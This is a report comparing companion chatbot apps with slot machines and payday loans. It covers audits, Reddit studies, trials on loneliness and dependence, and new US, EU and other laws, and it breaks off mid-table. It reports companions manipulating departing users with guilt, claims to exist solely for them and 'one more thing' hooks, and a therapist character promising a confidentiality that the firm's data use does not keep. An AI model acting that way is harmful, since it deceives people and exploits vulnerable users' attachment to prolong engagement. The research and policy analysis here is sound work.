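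These tests don't show whether Replika and Character.AI target vulnerable people or whether My AI avoids doing so, because testers tried each app with only one invented user. Replika may show the same offers to a contented user who flirts. To detect targeting, testers would need to try the same app with two otherwise similar users, one of them lonely or distressed, and compare the offers and messages each received. Companion apps suit this test well because a researcher can write both users' messages.

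The testers also checked age limits. Character.AI and My AI turned away users who gave an age below the minimum, but then let them sign up with the same email address and a higher age. Replika blocked the address, and clearing the browser's data did not remove the block. Most of the loot box games that asked for a player's age were similarly easy to enter.

### Which features have older counterparts

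| Feature in companion apps | Closest older feature | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Paid card draws in Linky | Loot boxes | Same design |
| Daily currency for opening the app | Daily rewards in video games | Same design |
| Relationship levels | Player levels in video games | Close, but the score seems to measure affection |
| Payment for romance or more messages | Rollover fees | Partial: the user pays to continue but has no debt |
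| Unclear steps for cancelling | "Reverse withdrawals" at online casinos | Partial: both undermine a decision to stop |
| Guilt at parting | None in gambling or lending | No match |
| Memory of confidences | None in gambling or lending | No match |

Regulators can apply the same rule to a companion app when it uses the same design as a regulated product. For instance, PEGI's age-rating rule for games that reward players for returning could also cover a companion app that gives users gems every morning.

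Chen and Hiniker point out that websites have long worded their buttons to make users feel guilty about declining an offer. A companion may plead with a user who tries to leave, which slot machines and payday lenders don't do, and it can fit the plea to the user's own history. Firms can easily rewrite a fixed button, but preventing a language model from ever producing such a plea is harder. Joshi and colleagues recommend that chatbots avoid guilt-inducing language as a default response when a user tries to end a conversation.

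Memory poses a different problem, because many users want it. Reviewers of Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot complain that characters forget basic facts about them. Memory also makes a companion harder to replace, since a user who switches apps has to start again with a character that knows nothing about them. It also gives the firm information that a bookmaker rarely has. Maya's therapist character told her that their conversations would stay confidential, but Character.AI uses the information it collects to train its models, according to its privacy policy. Snapchat's policy allows it to use what people tell My AI for advertising. A regulator could restrict these uses without limiting what the character remembers.

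### What users write on Reddit

Audits cover only the first days or weeks of use, whereas posts on Reddit can describe years. *Frictionless Love* draws on nearly 250,000 posts from seven Reddit communities. A language model searched them for descriptions of exchanges with a companion and found 8,207. It then looked for six signs of addiction: a companion that dominates the user's life, use of the companion to change one's mood, growing attachment, anxiety after stopping, disruption to daily life, and failure to quit. When people checked a small sample, the model's labels for these signs were 80 per cent accurate.

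The study set a low threshold for signs of addiction. One user wrote that she had sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was now blushing and distracted at work. The study counted this as two signs, but someone with a new human boyfriend could have written the same thing. Disruption to daily life is a more serious sign, and it appeared in 25 per cent of exchanges with companions acting as coaches, yet the paper's example of a role that needs stricter regulation is the romantic companion. Coaches may deserve as much attention, although people whose lives are already disrupted may be more likely to seek one, which could help explain the figure.

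*The AI Genie Phenomenon* searched specifically for posts about addiction. Of 334 posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive, 197 mentioned symptoms. Of those 197, 55 per cent described being preoccupied with the chatbot, 32 per cent said that it interfered with other parts of life, and 23 per cent reported trying and failing to cut down.

The "genie" of the title is the idea that users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. A slot machine does nearly the opposite, since it usually withholds what the player wants. The study links its main types of addiction to design elements such as customisation and agreeable, instant replies, but not to unpredictable rewards. If these users are right about what hooked them, removing friction matters more than unpredictable rewards. But they may be wrong about the cause, just as few gamblers would name a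 variable-ratio schedule as their problem.

None of these percentages measures how common addiction is. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 20 have serious trouble stopping. If half of those 20 post about it, and one in 100 of the other users posts about the app, each group will write about ten posts. About half the posts would then describe a problem that affects 2 per cent of users. *Frictionless Love* has a further bias because it included posts from the large Character.AI community only if they were popular with other readers. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that 11 per cent of 318 posts asked for advice on quitting Character.AI, but this does not measure how common addiction is either.

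Posts are more useful for learning what quitting involves. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon*, people rated attempts simply to stop or cut down, often by deleting the app or account, as helpful in only 13 of 28 entries. Hobbies and similar substitutes, such as writing stories or gaming, did better, at least among people hooked on role-play, who called them helpful in 18 of 19 entries. People who succeeded may be keener to recommend their method, so the true success rate is probably lower.

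Some users lose a companion because the company changes it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the account of a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder and more distant, the user felt rejected, grieved and left the platform. 404 Media reports that Replika users suffered mental health crises in 2023 after the company made its chatbots less romantic. Britain could cut the maximum stake on betting terminals all at once, but a rule that makes companions less affectionate may need to take effect gradually, with warning and support for the people most attached to them.

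## Experiments on companion chatbot users

Audits have found that some companions send pleading messages to users who are leaving, and that some users say instant, agreeable replies hooked them. Experiments can test whether such designs change what people do, because researchers randomly assign people to different versions. Some experiments change a single message and record what users do over the next few minutes. Others give people a chatbot for weeks and then measure their loneliness or dependence.

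### When the user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the firm advance notice that slot machine operators don't get. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that nearly a quarter of users on three apps did so. To see how companion apps respond, the researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, it sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now".

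The researchers looked for emotional manipulation in the replies, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. They found it in 59 per cent of replies on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none, and including it lowers the average to about 31 per cent. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but one app isn't enough to show that a focus on wellbeing is the reason.

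In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot the team built on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye on a fictional app, followed by one of the same five lines or a blander neutral reply. They rated how likely they would be to quit the app or criticise it to others. The table combines these results with the audit's.

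| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) | Intention to criticise (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
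| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five lines kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, raising time by about one standard deviation and messages by 1.3, which is large for a single sentence. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to messages, and is so high partly because the neutral group sent almost none. The "one more thing" line added 82 seconds and about three messages.

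Part of that gain may have little to do with manipulation. The neutral farewell ended the conversation, while a person who hears that there is one more thing will usually ask what it is. A version in which Jessie asked an ordinary question, such as what the user was doing that evening, would show how much of the effect comes from giving the user something to answer. Participants also said goodbye because the experiment required it, so they may have been less determined to leave than someone who had to be somewhere else.

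### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Participants then rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" line. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect.

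People can't always explain their own behaviour accurately, especially afterwards, but a second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding on enjoyment. The "one more thing" line raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while expected enjoyment of continuing stayed at around 57. The line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect evidently doesn't depend on attachment, although neither chat resembles a relationship that has lasted for years.

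The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about 75 per cent, the user said again that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent they responded politely. One participant reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". So some people kept talking out of courtesy to a machine, a motive that gambling and lending researchers had no reason to measure.

The risk to the firm came mainly from the crudest tactics. When the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm or claimed to exist only for them, people were much more inclined to quit and to criticise the app. "One more thing" had no significant effect on either, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Bad publicity might therefore discourage firms from creating possessive characters but not from using "one more thing", the most effective tactic. However, people reported these intentions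 after reading one short exchange, and actual cancellations could differ.

Awareness of manipulation may offer some protection. According to a summary of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay in the conversation because they are curious.

The most effective line was one of the less common, making up 15.5 per cent of the manipulative replies, or about six in every 100 replies to a goodbye across the five apps that used such tactics. A firm that had tuned its replies purely to prolong sessions would probably use the line more often. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. If they emerge from training, a rule that required proof of intent would be hard to enforce.

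### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes a 28-day trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran to study wellbeing, which time spent with a chatbot does not measure. Participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a voice with a more engaging personality, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. The nine resulting groups averaged 109 people each.

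The comparison of the two voices comes close to testing warmth alone, because both used the same technology. One was told to be engaging, and the other, the neutral voice, was told to be more distant and professional. According to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Participants who already showed high emotional dependence or problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. The trial therefore does not support requiring chatbots to be colder, at least for people who use them for a few minutes a day.

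People assigned personal topics to discuss with the chatbot ended up lonelier than those who could choose their own, but they were less dependent on it and showed fewer signs of problematic use. These differences faded among people who used it for longer. If the differences are real, a rule that steered users away from intimate subjects might reduce loneliness but increase dependence and problematic use.

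The researchers adjusted many of these comparisons for how long each person used the chatbot, which can hide some of the harm. Suppose an engaging voice makes some people talk for an hour a day, and talking that long makes them lonelier. Comparing people who talked for equally long would miss that harm, because the voice caused it by making them talk longer. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. A regulator would want the unadjusted difference between the groups, which includes any harm from longer use.

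By the end of the month, participants on average were slightly less lonely but socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether either change would have happened without it. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who left may have reacted differently. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so they could not detect a change in the first few days.

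The people who spent the most time on ChatGPT socialised less by the end and became more dependent, and their use became more problematic. But the researchers did not assign time at random. Someone who has a bad month may see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. A trial that capped half the participants at, say, ten minutes a day could test whether heavy use causes these problems.

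### How concentrated emotional use is

OpenAI also analysed ordinary ChatGPT use. Phang and colleagues report about 36 million automated classifications of just over 3 million conversations, or around 12 per conversation. A language model checked the conversations for signs such as loneliness, pet names or requests for support, and no person read them. OpenAI's announcement refers to nearly 40 million "interactions", which can easily be mistaken for conversations.

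Most conversations contained no such signs. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most triggered the typical check in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most heavy users did not become more emotional over the study period, although a small group did and another became less so.

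This resembles the concentration of gambling spending, but the figures aren't comparable. The gambling studies rank all gamblers by how much they spend, while this one ranks people who were already unusually heavy users by how emotional their conversations are. It therefore can't show what share of OpenAI's income comes from emotionally attached users. Still, ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so even one attached user in 10,000 would mean 40,000 people.

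Harm is also hard to detect in a trial when it is concentrated in a few users. If ten people in a group of 100 became one point more dependent on a five-point scale and the others did not change, the group's average would rise by only 0.1 points.

The two parts of the research show why correlations from ordinary use can mislead about cause and effect. In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text chats. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations contained more emotional signs on average. One likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Claims that companion apps make people lonely call for the same caution, since lonely people may choose those apps.

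### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The evidence that chatbots help in the short term is fairly good. De Freitas, who led the work on farewells, also co-wrote *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), whose title states its conclusion. One of its experiments compared conversations with a chatbot, a human and a chatbot posing as a human. Both papers can be right, because an app can comfort people during a conversation and pressure them when they try to end it.

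But relief right after a conversation may not last. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

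Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a person, and by about 2 per cent both among those who used Sam and in the journal group, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Without the journal group, the small fall among Sam's users might have looked like a benefit of the chatbot. The ChatGPT trial had no such comparison, so the fall in loneliness there may not have been due to the chatbot.

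Sam's one advantage over the journal was that students reported less negative mood after chatting with it. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The trial did not test this explanation. Testing it would take another experiment, perhaps with a chatbot presented as having troubles of its own, but that might also make users feel responsible for the chatbot.

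The human partners also had the advantage of meeting participants briefly in person before they began texting (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*), and a fellow student can suggest meeting for lunch. Most participants were not very lonely to begin with, so there was limited room for improvement. With roughly 100 students in each group, the trial could also have missed a small benefit from Sam. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who may have no willing stranger to text.

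Very few students kept talking to the chatbot, Sam, after the trial, whereas a third of those with human partners exchanged contact details. Sam had no subscription or levels to unlock, and presumably didn't plead with users to stay. This suggests that agreeable, instant replies and constant support are not enough to create a compulsion in people who have other company, though they might be in people who don't.

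*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found little change in a trial of Replika, a commercial companion. Some participants chatted with Replika over several weeks and others played word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. This is evidence against large benefits or large harms for the average new user, but people who agree to try Replika for a study may differ from those who seek it out.

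The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for treatment, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, one group used Therabot and the other stayed on a waiting list. This comparison can show whether Therabot is better than waiting for help, but not whether it is better than a journal or a human. A good result also would not apply to a romantic companion, which has a different purpose.

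The evidence over longer periods is only correlational. Dunn and Dunigan Folk surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who increased their chatbot use tended to be lonelier later, and people who became lonelier tended to use chatbots more afterwards. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small, and warned against calling the pattern a spiral because other changes in people's lives could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

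### How the evidence compares with slot machine research

The evidence that manipulative farewells prolong a session is stronger than the evidence that near misses do. Attempts to replicate the early near-miss findings mostly failed. The farewell effects were large, but the same team ran both experiments on the same chatbot, so an independent replication would be more useful than another audit of apps.

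Longer use is much less clearly linked to harm for chatbots than for slot machines. An extra spin on a slot machine has a known expected cost, but an extra 82 seconds with a companion may be harmless or may be the start of a sleepless night. Chatbot trials that run for weeks, much longer than most slot machine experiments, could measure such harm. So far, they have mostly compared whole chatbots, personalities or topics, and have not tested the specific features that worry regulators.

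Researchers in both fields also know least about the people most at risk. Slot machine experiments often leave out problem gamblers, and OpenAI and MIT excluded anyone under 18. The responses of paid volunteers who chat for fifteen minutes are a poor guide to how a bereaved person or a lonely 14-year-old would respond to a companion chatbot whose messages beg them to stay.

None of these chatbot experiments varied how predictable the rewards in a conversation were, even though the comparison with slot machines depends most on this feature. The "one more thing" line comes closest to an unpredictable reward, because users do not know what they will hear. But each person received it only once, and a reinforcement schedule works through repetition.

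A fairly simple experiment could directly test the comparison between companions and slot machines. Researchers could build two versions of a companion that send equally affectionate messages, one after every tenth message from the user and the other at random intervals averaging ten messages. If people with the random version chatted for longer, or kept chatting for longer after the affectionate messages stopped, that would support the comparison. If both groups behaved alike, a ban on unpredictable rewards would still make sense for card draws and mini-games, but there would be little reason to apply it to conversation.

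## What the new companion chatbot laws borrow from the older rules

Legislators have acted without such an experiment. By September 2026 twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's governor signed a second, much stricter law in October, and the European Commission has proposed two laws that would apply across the EU. Most of these rules have not taken effect yet. Their texts show which tools lawmakers chose and whom they wanted to protect, but not whether firms will comply or users will benefit.

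### Notices, reminders and crisis protocols

New York's first companion chatbot law, from 2025, requires firms to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*). Firms must also detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires firms to tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. If a firm knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Firms must also publish a crisis protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is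 greater.

The July 2025 draft, which an industry coalition opposed, was tougher. According to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025), it would have required firms to notify all users every three hours, undergo regular outside audits, and take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use. Legislators later removed these requirements, along with the clause on variable rewards.

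The annual reports to the state also became less informative. The draft would have made firms count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law requires them to count only crisis referrals, starting in July 2027. If two firms each have 10,000 users in distress, and one detects 9,000 while the other detects 1,000, the second will report far fewer referrals and may look safer.

California's break reminder resembles the display of playing time on British online slots, but it comes only after three hours. The law applies to "continuing" interactions without defining the word, so a teenager who chats from 4 to 6.30 and again from 7 to 9.30 may spend five hours with the chatbot without seeing a reminder.

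Telling people that a chatbot is not human also differs from telling borrowers what a loan costs. Many payday borrowers didn't know what their loan would cost over three months. Chatbot users, as Fraser and colleagues point out, typically know they are not talking to a person and become attached anyway. The notice is easy to provide and may help a few people, but it gives most users no new information.

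The two laws also differ in which products they cover. New York's first law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" research, efficiency or technical help, so it may not apply to ChatGPT. California's law exempts bots "used only for" such purposes, so it seems to cover ChatGPT. Someone who forms a relationship with a general-purpose chatbot may therefore be protected in California but not under New York's first law.

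### What the twelve state laws share

All 12 state laws require firms to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to maintain a crisis protocol, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

Every state except New York and Rhode Island adds protections for minors. These generally require reasonable measures to block sexual content, prevent emotional dependency and stop chatbots from manipulating minors into longer use, for instance by offering points. Colorado's ban on unpredictable rewards resembles the clause that California dropped. So lawmakers have borrowed from slot machine research, but mainly to protect children.

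Most of the laws apply these protections when a firm knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This gives firms some incentive not to ask users their age. Colorado and Georgia instead require firms to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though in Georgia those efforts need only be proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content.

Connecticut's law is much stricter as written. It forbids firms to offer minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Suppose a filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 sexual replies. Another state might accept the filter as a reasonable measure, but the chatbot is still capable of producing the remaining reply. Since no firm can guarantee what a language model will generate, a strict reading of Connecticut's law would come close to banning companions for minors.

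### New York's twelve banned features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's second companion chatbot law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that firms may not offer to anyone under 18. The law covers ChatGPT and any other generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, unless the system serves only a narrow purpose such as customer service.

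Five of the features involve posing as a person or a friend. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of human emotions, even while playing a fictional character. It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with a child, or authority over them. It may not offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the child asks for them, and it may not mislead children into thinking it is not a machine or that it has feelings. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

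The bill also prohibits two features that involve the child's feelings: flattery and sycophancy, and unprompted questions or remarks about the child's emotions. Four others are replies that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; replies that encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; sexually explicit material; and replies that put engagement ahead of the system's safety guardrails. The twelfth prohibited feature is using what the child confided in the past.

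Several of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested would break these rules. "I exist solely for you", for example, implies a personal relationship. But a chatbot that says it has "one more thing" to tell a departing child claims no friendship, emotion or opinion, so the line that prolonged conversations most may remain legal. The list also omits card draws, daily rewards and in-app currency, the features most like gambling.

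The rule on confidences bars a chatbot from using information about a child's health, wellbeing or personal life if the child shared it more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session. If a girl mentions at 4 p.m. that her parents are separating, closes the app and comes back at 5, the companion may not bring it up. The 12-hour limit therefore matters only in sessions that last longer than that. The bill doesn't define a session, so a firm could count both visits as one, but the companion would still have to drop the subject after 4 a.m. The firm can store what she said, because the clause restricts only its use.

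The age check extends the restrictions to many adults, because a firm may offer the twelve features only after an approved method has shown that the user is not a minor. The firm can accept a user's own statement that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Most of the loot box games that asked players their age would fail this test. Firms must offer more than one method of checking, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the firm. They must generally delete the information immediately afterwards.

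The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, any profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a chatbot makes one forbidden remark to each of 1,000 children, and a court counts every remark, the maximum penalty is $25 million. South Korea's maximum fine for ignoring an order about loot box odds is much smaller.

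New York also prepared for the corporate arrangements that payday lenders used. Courts must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would stop the state from recovering what it is owed. Purpose may be hard to prove, and the "predominant economic interest" test for payday lenders doesn't require it.

### The European proposals

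The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Its chatbot rules, like New York's, would apply unless the firm has established that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Firms would have to avoid designs that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal is narrower than her description, because it would still allow a friendly companion that is unlikely to create dependency.

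The main worry in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) is that firms can't tell in advance where attachment becomes dependency. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and invite them to come back. No single message looks harmful, but months of them might be. The behaviour can also come from how developers train a model, which the relevant article does not expressly address.

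The KIDS Act would stop chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations unless safety requires it, so a chatbot could still remember that a child had mentioned suicide the night before. New York's clause on confidences has no safety exception.

The Commission's proposal relies on parental controls for companions and sets no minimum age, although it would generally bar children under 13 from holding social media accounts. Members of the European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for companions unless parents agree, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions the reliance on parental controls using a survey of 970 French children and teenagers and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 16 per cent regularly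 used AI companions. In the same age group, 40 per cent said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26 per cent of parents thought their child did. Parents who underestimate their children's use have less reason to switch the controls on.

On 11 November the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a wider reform of consumer law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, it would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s, require firms to publish the odds and let players of any age switch loot boxes off. It would also ban selling minors items that help them win or progress in a game. Petrov (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that there is still dispute over how many games will count as aimed at minors. The act would cover Linky's card draws if the final law defines loot boxes by how they work and not by the kind of app that sells them.

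Other provisions fit companion apps more directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), firms would have to display the real-money value of anything priced in a currency that users buy. Where minors use the product, firms would also have to keep that currency off for them until a parent approves it. Adults would get an "off switch" for features that firms designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so. This is one of the few new design rules meant for adults, but they would have to use the switch themselves, and few gamblers use the optional tools they have. It is also unclear whether the switch would have to cover the questions a companion asks at the end of each turn.

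A change in a definition could matter as much as the off switch. EU law on unfair practices protects consumers' "transactional decisions", and the proposal makes clear that these include continuing to use a service, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Making users feel guilty when they say goodbye could then be unlawful even if they never pay anything.

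Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital rules. A regulator might use such a clause against designs like Valve's X-ray scanner. When Britain's Gambling Commission opposed bookmakers' roulette-style games, it had to appeal to the spirit of its rules. The European Commission would have a written prohibition to enforce and could fine firms up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

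Neither proposal is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on final texts. The Digital Fairness Act would then apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Audits, age bars and lawsuits

California dropped audits from SB 243 but required them a year later. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under which chatbot developers must work out how their products could harm children, explain what they did to prevent that harm and undergo an audit by an independent body (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Auditors may be able to examine instructions and internal tests that outside researchers never see. South Korea's case against Nexon depended on similar internal documents.

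In June 2026 the British government announced that it would ban under-18s from using "romantic companion" chatbots. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) objects that teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT, and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. The ban would miss those conversations unless the government defines a companion by how people use it.

Australia regulates chatbots through an industry code that its online safety regulator can enforce with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues note that the code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to comply. A similar rule for loot boxes would make Apple responsible for illegal ones in its store.

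Existing consumer law may apply to chatbots even without these statutes. Levy reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of state consumer protection laws. If the states win, firms could be liable for designs that no chatbot law mentions.

### Which older tools lawmakers have used

The table matches the main provisions with their closest older counterparts.

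| Older tool | Earlier example | Version for companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ban | Autoplay on British online slots | New York's twelve features, Colorado's clause on unpredictable rewards, the KIDS Act's clause on dependency |
| Disclosure | Payday loan costs, loot box odds | AI notices in all 12 states, currency prices in the Digital Fairness Act |
| Default limit | Parental consent for loot boxes | The KIDS Act's limit on memory, New York's restrictions on users whose age is unchecked |
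| Optional limit | Deposit limits at online casinos | Parental controls, the Digital Fairness Act's off switch |
| Age bar | Brazil's loot box ban for minors | Britain's plan for romantic companions |
| Audit | The CFPB's examination of lenders' files | California's 2026 law |
| Duty to act on signs of harm | Alerts on new British gambling machines | Crisis protocols in all 12 states |
| Rule against evasion | Austin's seven-day rule for new payday loans | The Digital Fairness Act's Article 29, New York's rule on affiliates |
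| Duty on intermediaries | Oklahoma's penalties for casino suppliers | Australia's rules for model platforms |

Gambling has stake limits and loans have price caps, but none of these laws or proposals caps what a user can spend on a companion. None sets a binding time limit for adults or creates a self-exclusion register, which would let someone who keeps reinstalling companion apps bar themselves from all of them at once. None requires firms to hold a licence, the requirement that made a warning so effective against British bookmakers. LegiPlex's *Companion chatbots* lists a California bill, AB 1988, on "crisis interruption pauses", which appear to be compulsory breaks only for users in crisis.

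The rules on slot machines and payday loans mostly protect adults, whereas most of the design rules for chatbots protect only minors. Adults in California still get a crisis referral if they mention suicide, and a notice if they might mistake the chatbot for a person.

### Objections to the new laws

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several of New York's terms are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a student shares an essay and the chatbot praises the opening paragraph, a firm can't be sure whether that counts as feedback or flattery, so it may make the chatbot blander than the law requires. Fraser and colleagues worry instead that specific lists miss harms that develop gradually within a relationship. They want firms to have a general duty of care, which would cover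 more designs but leave firms even less certain about what is allowed.

Age checks can mistake minors for adults and adults for minors. Suppose an app has 100,000 users, a tenth of them minors, and its age estimate is wrong for 5 per cent of each group. It will treat 500 minors as adults and 4,500 adults as minors. Those adults must prove their age or accept a restricted chatbot. Some may reasonably refuse to identify themselves to a company that also holds their private conversations.

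The bans also remove things that may benefit children. New York's rule against posing as a human character would seem to stop a history class from interviewing a simulated Abraham Lincoln. A 17-year-old could not ask a chatbot which of two novels it prefers. Ambrose wants legislators to allow emotionally engaging chatbots that make information appealing, and to teach children how unhealthy relationships with technology develop. Children could also lose their companions suddenly, because New York's law takes effect only nine weeks after the governor signed it. Fraser and colleagues recommend introducing such restrictions gradually and with notice, since some children already rely on these companions.

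Free speech challenges are probably the greatest legal threat to the new laws in the United States. The California committee warned that even SB 243's annual reports might count as compelled speech. It cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they moderate controversial content. New York's ban on opinions and flattery goes further, because it restricts what a chatbot can say in reply to a question. A court could strike down those clauses and keep the rest, because the bill allows its parts to stand separately. A rule about displaying the price of in-app currency would be easier to defend.

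### Early evidence of compliance

Nobody seems to have published a check of whether companion apps comply with the new state laws, although California's has been in force for 11 months. Researchers could test this much as they do for loot boxes. They could open accounts in California that give the user's age as 15, chat for more than three hours and record whether a reminder appears. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) tested apps, but against European law.

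A check on break reminders should record how a reminder looks as well as whether it appears. SB 243 requires a "clear and conspicuous" reminder but doesn't regulate its buttons, which were the weakness of ChatGPT's version. Firms' first annual reports to California, due from July 2027, won't help with this check, because they must include crisis referrals but not how often the firm reminded a child to take a break.

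## Which regulatory tools carry over to companion chatbots

Whether an older regulatory tool will work on a chatbot's conversation depends on whether a rule can name and measure the harmful feature, whether the firm can restore the effect by other means, whether an outsider can check compliance, and what benefit users would lose. For example, an outsider can check a break reminder with a clock, but can't check compliance with New York's ban on flattery that way.

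| Tool | Can a rule measure the feature? | How the effect could return | Can an outsider check? | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
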